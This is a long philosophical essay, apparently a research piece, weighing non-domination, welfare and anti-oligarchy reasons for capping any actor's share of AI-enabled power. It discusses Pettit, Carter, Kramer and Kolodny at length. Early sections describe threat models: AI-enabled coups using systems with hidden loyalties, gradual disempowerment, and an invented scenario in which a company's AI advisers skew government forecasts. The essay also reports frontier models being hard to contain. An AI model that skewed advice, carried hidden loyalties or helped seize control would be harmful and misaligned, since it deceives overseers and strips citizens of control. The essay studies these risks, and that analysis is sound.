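# Non-domination, welfare and anti-oligarchy as reasons to cap AI-enabled power

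## What a cap on AI-enabled power is, and three reasons for one

A cap on AI-enabled power is a permanent limit on the share of that power that any one person, company or state may hold. AI-enabled power is the ability, gained by controlling advanced AI, to secure outcomes even when other people resist. This definition follows the one in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026), which is adapted from the sociologist Max Weber.

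People might want a cap on AI-enabled power because nobody should live at another's mercy, because lives will probably go better if no one holds too much power, or because great private power tends to turn into political rule by a few. All three reasons apply to a brutal dictator, so it is hard to tell which one explains the objection to him. When the dominant power is kind, constrained or popular, some of these reasons apply without the others.

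### What the ceiling limits

Suppose s is the largest share of the world's AI-enabled power that any actor may control, P is the total and pᵢ is the part that actor i controls. The cap requires that pᵢ/P ≤ s for every actor, at every time. Because the shares sum to one, at least 1/s actors must hold some of the power. That means at least two actors if s is a half, and at least ten if s is a tenth. The cap does not limit the total, so a company at the ceiling could keep building stronger systems as long as others kept pace. A cap therefore differs from a pause or a speed limit on AI development.

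No one can measure p directly, so whether a cap would bind today depends on the choice of proxy. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. At least one of them must then hold more than 22 per cent, so a cap of a fifth on computing capacity would already bind. Income is much less concentrated. The researcher Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent. Both proxies are incomplete, since cloud companies rent out capacity that they own but do not wholly control, and income leaves out armies. It also matters who counts as one actor. If a government can command its AI companies, it makes little sense to count their shares separately from its own.

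A cap on AI-enabled power takes away some of an actor's ability to do something, with no need to show that anyone has misused it. A rule on use, such as a law that forbids a government to spy on its opponents with AI, leaves the ability in place and penalizes its misuse. The difference is like that between a ban on private armies and a law against assault. Most published proposals are closer to rules on use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and steps to empower several actors who could prevent a coup. Only the last of these comes close to a cap. The case for going further is that rules on use need an enforcer, and there might be no one strong enough to enforce them against a sufficiently dominant actor.

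### Why AI raises the question

Rulers have always needed soldiers to march, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce something to tax, any of whom could refuse. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. A leader with that many subordinates has to persuade them that the undertaking is good, or at least tolerable, whereas AI workforces could do the same work without being persuaded.

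Stead and Hobbs call the general effect "human redundancy". People have kept a stake in the institutions around them because those institutions depended on their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government. Automation could weaken each of these forms of dependence. Heads of state have also relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and company leaders have relied on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could replace all of these people.

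80,000 Hours describes how AI could help a few people gain control through power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people know. In an automated military coup, whoever controls enough military AI systems uses them to seize the state. This might be an official to whom the designers made the systems loyal, a developer who gave them a hidden loyalty, or a hacker. Economic forces could concentrate power without a coup. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people work and pay taxes, but that reason fades if AI companies supply most of the revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument further. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation, and that people could gradually lose their influence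 without anyone plotting to take it.

Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario in which the routes combine. An AI company called Apex gains three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, forecasts generated for the council predict economic collapse and China pulling ahead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because they control the AI systems that draft the proposals and evaluate the options.

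Several things could keep AI from concentrating power. Hadshar concedes that competition might keep strong models in many hands, that a leader's sudden burst of progress might stall and let rivals catch up, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression but adds that it helps citizens to organise, resist and expose corruption. That is some reason to doubt that concentration is the default, though a weaker one where the citizens' tools are much worse than the government's.

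*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay by an author who posts as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. It appeared in November through the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would therefore put the overall chance at 11 or 12 per cent, plus whatever risk remains if either fails. The ranges are wide, and the author says that the number mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

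The breakdown by route is probably more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. If this breakdown is even roughly right, a cap on companies that exempted states would leave most of the danger in place.

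AI companies already have much more powerful models than everyone else can use. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

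The report both strengthens and weakens the case for a cap. Holding back a dangerous model may be responsible, but it also leaves the strongest AI in the hands of a few firms, so a sincere concern for safety can lead to more concentrated power. But Mills's sources also said that the models are difficult to contain or control in internal tests. A company that cannot control its best system has less AI-enabled power than the system's abilities suggest. The 23 per cent figure assumes that alignment has been solved, which is not true at present.

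### Freedom from a master

The argument from freedom rests on an idea of liberty that Philip Pettit revived in his book *Republicanism* (1997). "Republican" here refers to a tradition, going back to Rome, that opposes freedom to mastery; it has nothing to do with any political party. Pettit's definition of domination has three parts. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has

1. the capacity to interfere,
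2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

The word "capacity" is crucial, since someone can have a capacity for years and never use it. To interfere is to remove, replace or misrepresent one of a person's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. Wrecking the bicycle removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, unchecked by the people subject to it. Pettit later preferred "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that the term describes a relationship and does not yet condemn it. Because the definition refers to particular choices, domination can be partial. An employer may have power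 over a worker's livelihood but not over the worker's religion. Republicans care most about a protected core of choices, the basic liberties, such as speech, association and movement.

The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, treats freedom as the absence of interference. It implies that a slave is free for as long as his master happens to leave him alone. Pettit disagrees, because the slave can do as he likes only with his master's permission. Every law that stops someone from doing something also reduces freedom as non-interference, even if the loss is worth it. But Pettit thinks that if citizens control the law, it interferes with them without dominating them.

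The non-domination argument for a cap starts from the republican view that people are free only if no one has uncontrolled power to interfere in their basic choices. An actor with a large enough share of AI-enabled power could interfere in anybody's basic choices, and nobody else could check it. The actor's good intentions would not help, since on this view only checks from outside the actor's own will reduce domination. The argument concludes that a society that owes its members freedom must keep any actor from acquiring such a share.

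Stead and Hobbs dispute the opening premise, holding that AI-derived power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. Some philosophers also dispute it, replying to Pettit that the likelihood of interference is what matters. The philosopher Adam Bales is closer to Pettit. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he classes illegitimate power over others as domination even if no one ever uses it, though he allows that sceptics may deny that merely having power disempowers anyone. His example of harmless power is a basketball coach who runs the team's training with the players' consent and for their good.

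The non-domination argument also has a gap when it is applied to states. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) separates "horizontal" domination, of citizens by one another, from the "vertical" question of how a state should relate to its citizens. A cap on a private company's power fits the horizontal problem well. For a state, the obvious republican remedy is to give citizens control over its power, and a further argument is needed to show that the power must also be small.

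### Better lives in expectation

The welfare argument starts from the premise that institutions should make lives go as well as possible in expectation, weighing each outcome by its probability. Its second premise is a prediction that, without a cap, the expected harm from AI-enabled power ending up with someone who misuses it would outweigh the cap's disadvantages. If both premises are true, they justify a cap without relying on a theory of freedom, but the argument fails if the prediction is false.

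Much of the case for the prediction is about how long bad rule could last. In the past, it has ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the army. 80,000 Hours expects AI-enabled concentration of power to reinforce itself, because those on top could use their lead in AI to secure the regime. Any harm could therefore last a very long time. There is also a concern that applies even to decent rulers. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. That leaves less room for moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. The essay also acknowledges that moral diversity has costs.

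The welfare argument must also take account of a cap's downsides. Hadshar's own list of objections includes the possibilities that concentration would reduce other risks from AI, that the future might be all right under a few rulers, and that attempts to spread power could backfire. Someone who gave these enough weight could accept the welfare premise and use it to defend concentrated power. The 23 per cent estimate cannot settle the matter, because it covers only the chance that very few people gain control, not what they would do with it.

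### Rule by a few

The moral premise of the argument against oligarchy is that members of a political community are entitled to a real share in ruling it, so rule by a small group is wrong even when the group rules well. The empirical premise is that great private power becomes political power. Money buys influence over legislators and the press, and AI-enabled power could bring more, including influence over the forecasts and advice on which a government acts, as it does for Apex in Hadshar's scenario. If no barrier can keep private power from becoming political, the remedy has to limit the private power itself.

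In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while behind the scenes a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The voters' welfare may be high, but they no longer govern themselves.

The argument's weak point is its claim that walls between private power and politics will fail. Campaign finance law, public ownership of key systems or independent advice for legislators might hold, at least for a while, and then a cap would be unnecessary. The argument also best explains why private fortunes and companies need a limit, whereas most of the risk in the Forethought estimate involves heads of government. It would apply to a president who turned an elected office into personal rule with an AI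 company's help. It gives much less reason to limit a state that holds an enormous share of AI-enabled power but remains answerable to its voters.

### Kind, constrained and popular power

Hypothetical cases can separate the three reasons by holding one thing fixed and varying another. If the dominant actor is reliably kind, the people under it lose little or nothing in welfare, so any remaining complaint must come from freedom or from the claim to share in ruling. If the actor is under a constitution, the question is whether its power is still uncontrolled in Pettit's sense. If the actor is popular, its subjects endorse the arrangement, which makes it harder to argue that the arrangement wrongs them.

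The method can mislead because a philosopher can stipulate that a ruler is kind, while people living under a real ruler can't be certain that the ruler is kind or will stay that way. Readers who feel uneasy about the kind ruler may still be responding to that doubt, in which case their unease is evidence for the welfare argument, not against it. Such a case can therefore show what a reason depends on, but not how often real rulers will fit the description.

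People who argue about concentrated AI power also tend to confuse three questions: whether dominance is bad, whether it wrongs anyone, and whether it justifies a cap in particular. A disease is bad for people but doesn't wrong them, because there is no one to blame for it. If concentrated power merely lowers the expected quality of life, it may likewise be bad without giving any individual a grievance. Conversely, on the republican view of freedom, a slave with a kind master may be wronged even if he is better fed and safer than he would be on his own.

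Neither answer is enough to justify a cap. Someone who thinks that dominance is bad, and that it wrongs everyone subject to it, could still prefer courts, elections, public ownership or strict rules on use, and might think a permanent ceiling too burdensome or too hard to enforce. A case for a cap must show that it works better than those alternatives and that it removes what is objectionable about dominance. Ten actors with a tenth of the power each would exactly meet the ceiling, but an ordinary person may still have no control over any of them.

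## The slave with a kind master: is unused power a loss of freedom?

Republicans built their account of freedom around the example of a slave with a kind master. The master has never interfered with him and lets him worship, speak and spend his free time as he pleases. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit explains that the Romans still counted such a slave unfree because he lived under a master, a *dominus*, however kind.

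If the Romans were right that unused power can take away freedom, an argument from freedom for capping AI-enabled power doesn't have to prove that the holders would abuse it. Otherwise, the argument needs a forecast of how they would behave.

### Power over a choice

Pettit's analysis starts with a single choice, treated as a set of options. The options exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and the person can take any of them. Suppose the slave has a free afternoon and can go to the market, visit his sister or stay at home. Differences that matter to nobody don't create further options, so in Pettit's own example, writing to a newspaper by post is the same option as writing to it by email.

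The master removes the slave's option of going to the market if he locks the gate, replaces it if he whips the slave for going, and misrepresents it if he lies that the market has closed. Offering the slave a coin to stay at home is not interference if the slave can refuse it, because the offer adds an option and leaves the others unchanged. A master who locks the gate for a good reason, such as a plague, still takes away the slave's freedom to go out.

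It also makes no difference whether the slave wanted to go to the market. Berlin argued that if only the blocking of a preferred option reduced freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He therefore held that every option has to be an open door, including the doors that nobody pushes. Pettit accepts this and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut a door at his own discretion. Where there is one, people get through only because he lets them, and Pettit calls this "standby" control. Berlin's own argument seems to support Pettit's addition, because if a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like his cell, it would be strange if he could do it by charming the warder into leaving the door unlocked.

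Someone dominates a choice if they have arbitrary power over it. Pettit warns against confusing this with a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to interfere for bad reasons. A wise master's power is as unchecked as a foolish one's, even if he seems to lack the power to interfere for bad reasons. A person can be dominated without knowing it. If a woman learns that for ten years someone could have interfered in her life at will, she learns that she was not fully free during those years. But the person with the power must know they have it, because in Pettit's view someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not able to interfere.

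Domination comes in degrees, depending on how severe the interference could be, how difficult or dangerous it would be for the person interfering, and how long the power lasts. A mugger in an empty alley has power over a passer-by for a few minutes, whereas a slave-owner's power lasts because it rests on law and wealth. An employer who is allowed to sack people for their politics also has lasting power, since even staff who speak their minds at every election can do so only because the employer lets them.

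### From choices to persons

Almost everyone has some power over other people's choices. A host can decide whether guests may smoke, but nobody would call the guests slaves. Pettit explains what makes a *person* unfree in terms of the basic liberties, the choices people need to live properly in their own society. His list includes speech, association, movement, religion, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. The list varies with culture and technology, so a free Roman's would have been quite different.

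A choice can be a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. It also has to stay worth having when everyone exercises it. If all the members of an assembly could speak whenever they wished, none of them would enjoy doing so. The law therefore has to shape the liberties before it can protect them, with rules of the road in one case and rules of debate in the other.

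A free person needs enough of these liberties and enough protection in exercising them, and needs both equally with others. Pettit quotes Cicero on liberty: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". He uses his "eyeball test" to decide how much is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

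The test concerns people's reasons for deference, not their feelings. A timid citizen who lowers her eyes before a neighbour still passes if the neighbour has no power over her. A slave fails even if he is defiant enough to stare his master down. Hoping to win someone's affection is also a reason to defer to him, but not the kind of reason that counts in the test.

The test allows a lot of inequality. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, as long as both can safely go where they like. It also does not require complete protection. Pettit thinks that trivial penalties may not matter, and that social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to keep the rich from using some of their powers. Free people can even suffer crimes, as long as they benefit equally from the system that protects them. The slave has no such protection, because his master can beat or sell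 him with the law's support.

### The objection from probability

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that slaves are nearly always very unfree, but think freedom as non-interference can explain why. Republicans often overlook that Carter and Kramer's version of this view counts combinations of actions as well as single actions, and weights each possible interference by its probability.

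Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, explains how this works. Suppose the slave could complain about his master on Monday, visit his sister on Tuesday and go to the temple on Wednesday. These actions make seven combinations: each one alone, three pairs and all three together. If the master would lock him up for complaining, the slave can still do any of the three things, but he loses the three combinations in which he complains and then does something else.

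For each combination S, let q(S) be the probability that someone else would prevent it if the person tried it. Carter adds these probabilities together to get what he calls expected preclusion:

E = Σ q(S).

The higher E is, the less free the person. E is 3 if the master is certain to lock the slave up for complaining, 0.06 if there is a 2 per cent chance that he would, and zero if there is no chance. Weighting by probability has some intuitive support. Carter points out that it would be odd to call two people equally free when one is 99 per cent certain to be stopped from doing something and the other only 1 per cent.

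Counting combinations also answers the example of the charming prisoner. He can walk out only if he has first been nice to the warder, so he has lost every combination in which he is rude and then walks out. A slave who keeps his master kind by flattering him has lost freedom in the same way, even if the master never interferes.

The remaining case is the master who would not interfere whatever the slave did. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, imagines a recluse who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him but so diffident that there is practically no chance he will. His neighbours don't have to adjust their behaviour to his wishes. Kramer thinks the recluse's strength takes no significant freedom from them, and that republicans distort the situation because they must say it takes a great deal.

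Kramer and Carter do not suggest that real slaves are like the recluse's neighbours. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) set out what it would take for a slave to be virtually as free as anyone else. The master would have to be extremely unlikely to interfere in any situation the slave could bring about, to sell him or give him away, or to die without having arranged for his release. The master would also have to refuse, for some private reason, to free him now. Carter and Shnayderman call this "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

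*How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter, 2008) argues that, in real cases, the republican and negative theories of freedom give nearly the same answers about who is freer than whom, even though they define freedom differently. If that is correct, the case of the kind master matters mainly as a test of what freedom is.

### Two per cent and five per cent

A numerical example can pull the theories apart. Suppose that a slave's master has a 2 per cent chance of interfering in any given year, while a citizen with full legal protection lives in a rough city and has a 5 per cent chance of being robbed. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one incident in 50 years is

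slave: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent;
citizen: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The slave can expect one interference in that time, and the citizen two and a half. On the probability view, the slave may therefore be freer than the citizen.

The slave isn't automatically freer than the citizen, because the incidents may differ in severity. A robber takes a purse, whereas a master can put a man in chains for life. If a robbery removes an amount r of the citizen's freedom and an interference removes an amount m of the slave's, the citizen's expected yearly loss is 0.05r and the slave's is 0.02m. The slave is less free if m is more than 2.5 times r, as it nearly always would be.

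Another problem with the 2 per cent is that Carter's probabilities concern what would happen if the person tried something, including things he would never dare to try. A master who interferes once in 50 years may have a very careful slave. If the slave ran away, the chance of interference might be close to 100 per cent. The record of a quiet household is therefore weak evidence of how free anybody in it is, and a defender of the probability view can insist on this as firmly as a republican can.

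The example works if we stipulate that the incidents are equally severe and that the 2 per cent applies whatever the slave does. The probability view then does rank him as freer. Suppose that his master now frees him and he moves to the rough city. His chance of suffering an incident over the next 50 years rises from 64 to 92 per cent, so on this view he has lost freedom. Most people would probably say that he has gained freedom and lost some safety, which is the judgment republicans want to explain.

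### Power as a present fact

Republicans reply that the slave can object to the master's power itself, however unlikely he is to use it, as well as to how the master may treat him. The master can sell the slave today even if he never will, just as a homeowner can sell a house she means to die in. A citizen can also complain about crime, but a robber breaks the law and the citizen can call on the police and the courts, whereas a master who interferes is exercising his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes this concern with capacity over willingness as perhaps the central insight of the republican revival. On this view, people need protection even in possible situations where others would very much like to interfere.

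Unused power can also have effects now. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Carter's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the republican example of a kind husband in a society that allows husbands to frustrate their wives' choices. He would never stop his wife from working, but employers may treat her differently because he could. The example is persuasive, but it does not clearly favour republicans, because employers who turn her away are closing off her options, and Carter can count that as a loss of freedom too.

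The reply is harder to defend in the case of a robber, who also has the capacity to interfere. If capacity alone were enough, he would dominate the citizen. Republicans usually answer that he can't interfere with impunity. In his entry, Carter asks what that means. If 70 per cent of stabbings led to prosecution, would everyone be free of domination by stabbers? Even if every stabbing led to prosecution, some would still happen, and it seems odd to deny that they take away the victims' freedom. Critics have extended the same point to argue that domination is everywhere, which would make it useless as a complaint.

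In *Revising republican liberty*, Kirby (2016) asks how a gentle giant with no interest in hurting anyone differs from a criminal whom the law deters. Both could attack, but neither will. Kirby argues that Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, another leading republican, can't both define unfreedom by the mere capacity to interfere and claim that deterrence promotes freedom, because deterrence doesn't remove that capacity.

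Pettit's fuller definition offers a partial answer. He counts an agent as dominating a choice if the agent can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". The prospect of prison is a danger, so the law does reduce the criminal's power in the relevant sense. But Pettit also says that an agent's ability to interfere varies with how psychologically congenial they find it. A master who would be sick with guilt after whipping someone might then have less power than one who would enjoy it. This concedes a lot, because a strong enough conscience could reduce a master's power to almost nothing, which would bring Pettit close to Kramer's verdict on the recluse.

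A better way to distinguish the giant from the criminal is to ask who controls the restraint. Citizens have some say over the law that deters the criminal, because they can demand more police, bring a case or vote for a different government. The slave has no say over his master's conscience and could do nothing if it changed. On this version of the reply, his complaint is that he has no control over the restraint that protects him, however strong it is. A lower probability of interference makes him safer but doesn't remove that complaint.

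The political theorists Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have tried to identify which unused powers matter without using probabilities. Suppose everyone learned for certain that a particular husband would never interfere with his wife. In a patriarchal society, employers might then offer her work, whereas in present-day San Francisco nobody would act differently. Ingham and Lovett conclude that the possibility of his interfering is "ignorable" in San Francisco, where his wife is free, but not in the patriarchal society. Critics reply that the news makes no difference in San Francisco only because people already think interference so unlikely, so the test still depends on probability. The critics also describe a terminally ill woman who has no wish to leave the house. News that her husband would never interfere would change nothing, but he could still lock her in. If having that power is enough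 to make her unfree, the test gives the wrong answer in her case.

### A loss of freedom or another evil?

Even if the slave has a complaint that doesn't depend on probability, it may not be a complaint about freedom. We can test this by changing the power and keeping everything else fixed. Suppose that Carter and Shnayderman's unrealistic master, who will certainly never interfere, signs a paper that frees the slave. The man's options and risks stay the same, but he no longer needs anyone's permission, and he can now insist on what he previously had to accept as a kindness. This change is important. Calling it a gain in freedom fits ordinary speech, since we say that the master freed him, but we may only mean that his legal status changed.

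Republicans find it harder to explain how a cruel master makes a slave less free than a kind one does. Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes a slave completely unfree, then actual interference cannot make him any less free, because he has no freedom left to lose. A slave in chains would be exactly as free as one who spends his afternoons at the market. They note that Pettit finds this implausible. One solution is to treat freedom as having two dimensions. Kramer quotes the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who separates the range of a person's options from the degree to which that range depends on another's will. The chained slave has fewer options, but both slaves' options depend equally on a master's will. Kramer objects that Simmonds never explains how the dimensions combine. Without that explanation, there may be no answer to whether the kind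 master's slave is freer than the robbed citizen.

The probability view also has an advantage where a power covers everybody but threatens only some. Carter and Shnayderman discuss the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the American government wider security powers. They compare Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The Act reduces their freedom equally if any possible use of the powers counts, however unlikely, but it reduces Musa's far more if uses are weighted by probability. Carter and Shnayderman are criticising a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini that drops Pettit's requirement that the power be arbitrary, but anyone who ignores probability will find it hard to explain why Musa has more to object to.

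Slavery is also an imperfect example of unused power. Jonah Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. This is plausible for slavery, since the law stops a slave from leaving, owning property or going to court, however pleasant his master may be. Kramer's recluse is a purer case, because no law entitles him to anyone's obedience, but the intuition that his neighbours are unfree is much weaker. Some of the force of the kind-master argument therefore seems to come from the institution of slavery and not from power alone.

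In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) takes a position between the two camps. He argues that domination makes freedom less valuable in several ways, rather than reducing the amount of it. The kind master's slave might then have as many options as anyone else, but a less valuable freedom. Niko Kolodny moves further from freedom and argues that the wrong lies in being another person's inferior.

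Carter's encyclopedia entry treats it as unsettled whether republicans have found a distinct kind of freedom. The example of the kind master is good evidence for a more modest claim, that a person can have a serious complaint about another's power even when nothing bad is likely to come of it. The freed slave's new standing is hard to explain otherwise. But the example is much weaker evidence that the complaint is about freedom, because Boccacci and Kolodny can explain the example as well as Pettit can.

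Pettit's eyeball test does not settle the matter either. If a master will certainly stay kind whatever the slave does, the slave has no good reason to fear him and no practical reason to defer to him. A republican who says the slave still fails the test needs some other reason for deference, such as the fact that the slave acts only by permission, but that assumes what the test was supposed to show.

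### Whether a cap needs a forecast

If the republican reply holds, supporters of a cap can argue from non-domination without predicting that anyone will abuse AI-enabled power. They would need evidence about what an actor's AI systems can do and whether courts, voters or rivals could stop the actor, but not about the actor's intentions, which outsiders have little hope of verifying. They would still have to predict that power will concentrate without a cap, but a prediction about who will hold power is easier to defend than one about how they will use it.

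Even if unused power doesn't reduce people's freedom, they can object to it without predicting abuse if it makes them inferior or makes their freedom less valuable. But this objection may carry less weight, because someone who puts freedom ahead of prosperity need not give the same priority to preventing every other evil. Defenders of a cap would also have to admit that it restricts somebody's freedom for the sake of something else.

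Someone who rejects the reply altogether could still support a cap. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's remark that anyone who wants to minimize the exercise of oppressive powers will typically do best to "minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place". If AI makes power last, even a small yearly risk of abuse adds up. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one abuse is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. But the result depends heavily on the forecast. If the yearly chance starts at 2 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 4 per cent.

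In practice, republicans and their critics will often support the same limits. They disagree about an actor that is nearly certain to behave well, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied the kind-master argument to a superintelligence of that sort. The probability view gives almost no reason to cap such an actor's power. Republicans have a reason, but they must also explain why a complaint that involves no expected harm should outweigh any losses the cap would cause.

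Republicans cannot derive a single worldwide cap on AI-enabled power from the kind-master argument. Power is too great under the eyeball test if it gives other people good reason for fear or deference, which depends on how well they are protected as well as on the size of anyone's share. A company with a twentieth of the world's AI-enabled power might be able to do as it liked with the people around it where courts are weak. A larger share might be harmless if a government could easily overrule the company that held it.

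## Nora and Torvald: is the wrong domination or inferiority?

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Torvald Helmer indulges his wife Nora. He gives her money to spend, calls her his squirrel and scolds her playfully for eating sweets. But the law puts him in charge, and she can't borrow money without his consent. Nora has secretly borrowed money anyway, forging her father's signature, to pay for a journey that saved Torvald's life. When he finds out, he tells her she is unfit to bring up their children. He forgives her as soon as the danger of scandal passes, but she leaves him.

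Pettit uses Nora and Torvald as an example in *Domination and Subordination*, his paper for a New York University colloquium in September 2026. His Torvald is kinder than Ibsen's. This Torvald is entirely goodwilled and may even regret the power the law gives him. A republican thinks Nora is still unfree, for the same reason as the slave with a kind master. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, would ask whether she is her husband's inferior. Whether the wrong is domination or inferiority matters for AI because a company or a machine could have power over people without being the kind of thing anyone can be inferior to.

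### Standing below another person

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues by elimination that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Philosophers usually explain political complaints by people's claims to have their lives improved, or by their rights against invasion of their bodies and property. Wilson's (2024) review of the book describes the main example, an idealized state that meets everyone's claims to improvement and uses force only in justified defence. Its subjects have neither complaint, yet many people think it would still have to justify its rule. Kolodny's explanation is that a state puts some people above others.

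Someone can be inferior because another person has power over her, as Torvald has over Nora, or because another person has more power than she does over everybody else. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society where many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but none to Black ones. Refusing a lift doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's choice, but white hitchhikers can get things from other people that Black hitchhikers can't.

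The remaining source of inferiority is status, or what Kolodny calls regard, meaning the respect, courtesy and willingness to help that a person gets from others. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, but the two penalties deter equally well. The law gives white people higher status, even though they gain no power from it.

As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power makes someone a superior only if the people involved register it. This happens if the stronger person uses the power or endorses it, for example by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him. It also happens if the weaker person submits, which includes fearing the power, feeling grateful that the stronger person doesn't use it, or merely acting afraid or grateful. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican liberty to AI, repeats Pettit's example of someone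 who heaps praise on an often belligerent spouse to avoid their temper. Nora does something similar when she plays the squirrel to get a favour out of Torvald.

Pettit therefore calls subordination "essentially subjective", which may go too far. Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* cites *The Pecking Order* for the point that people who discover an inferiority they hadn't recognized might still complain about the time before they discovered it. Pettit makes almost the same point about people who learn that someone once had power over them.

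Inferiority of this sort is very common, and most of it is harmless. Kolodny thinks it becomes objectionable only when nothing "tempers" it. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives examples of tempering factors. A flight attendant has authority over passengers only on the plane, and a teacher can tell students to do only certain things. It also helps if the inequality is brief, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two are equals in some other relationship. Nora has almost none of this protection. Her marriage is meant to last for life, it covers her home, money and children, and she can leave only by giving the children up.

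The state is also hard to leave and has very broad power, so Kolodny adds further factors for officials. Impersonal reasons must justify their offices, officials must have no more discretion than those reasons support, and the people under them should have an equal opportunity to influence what they do. Equal influence is not enough by itself. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, points out that a slave who chose his next master together with a million fellow slaves would hardly be less of a slave. Sharp thinks Kolodny can answer this, since the factors are meant to work together.

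### Would a better husband be enough?

Pettit grants that he and Kolodny start from the same examples, above all slavery and caste. But he thinks that power over others is what makes someone a master, and that the master's victims rank below him only because everybody can see he has that power. The examples can't settle which of them is right, because the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", as the philosopher Jake Zuehl says in a passage Pettit quotes.

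Pettit's better argument is that domination and subordination have different remedies. A law that secured Nora's basic liberties against her husband would end his domination, whatever either of them felt about it. Without such a law, his goodwill would not end it, because he could still interfere. On Pettit's reading, Nora's subordination would end if Torvald stopped using and endorsing his power, even if the law stayed the same. Changing the law might not end it, since people can go on believing in a hierarchy after the law has abolished it. Pettit concludes that non-domination makes a much stronger case for law.

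He also points out an awkward consequence of Kolodny's view. If Nora could end her subordination by treating Torvald with indifference or defiance, she would be partly to blame for it when she didn't, which seems harsh given that she could lose her children.

Both arguments are weaker than they look, because each way of registering power on Pettit's list is enough by itself. If Nora feels grateful to Torvald for leaving her alone, she is submitting, even if he doesn't want her to, and a kind husband is especially likely to make his wife grateful. Her defiance wouldn't help either if he kept giving orders, so they would both have to change.

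Pettit also considers only Torvald's power over Nora. However kind Torvald was, she would still have less power over third parties than men have, and less standing with them. A banker, for example, would still ask for her husband's consent. Kolodny therefore has his own strong reason to reform marriage law, and his example of unequal penalties shows that his objection applies even to a law that gives nobody extra power. Pettit still has a narrower but important point, which is that law is indispensable against domination, whereas subordination has other possible remedies.

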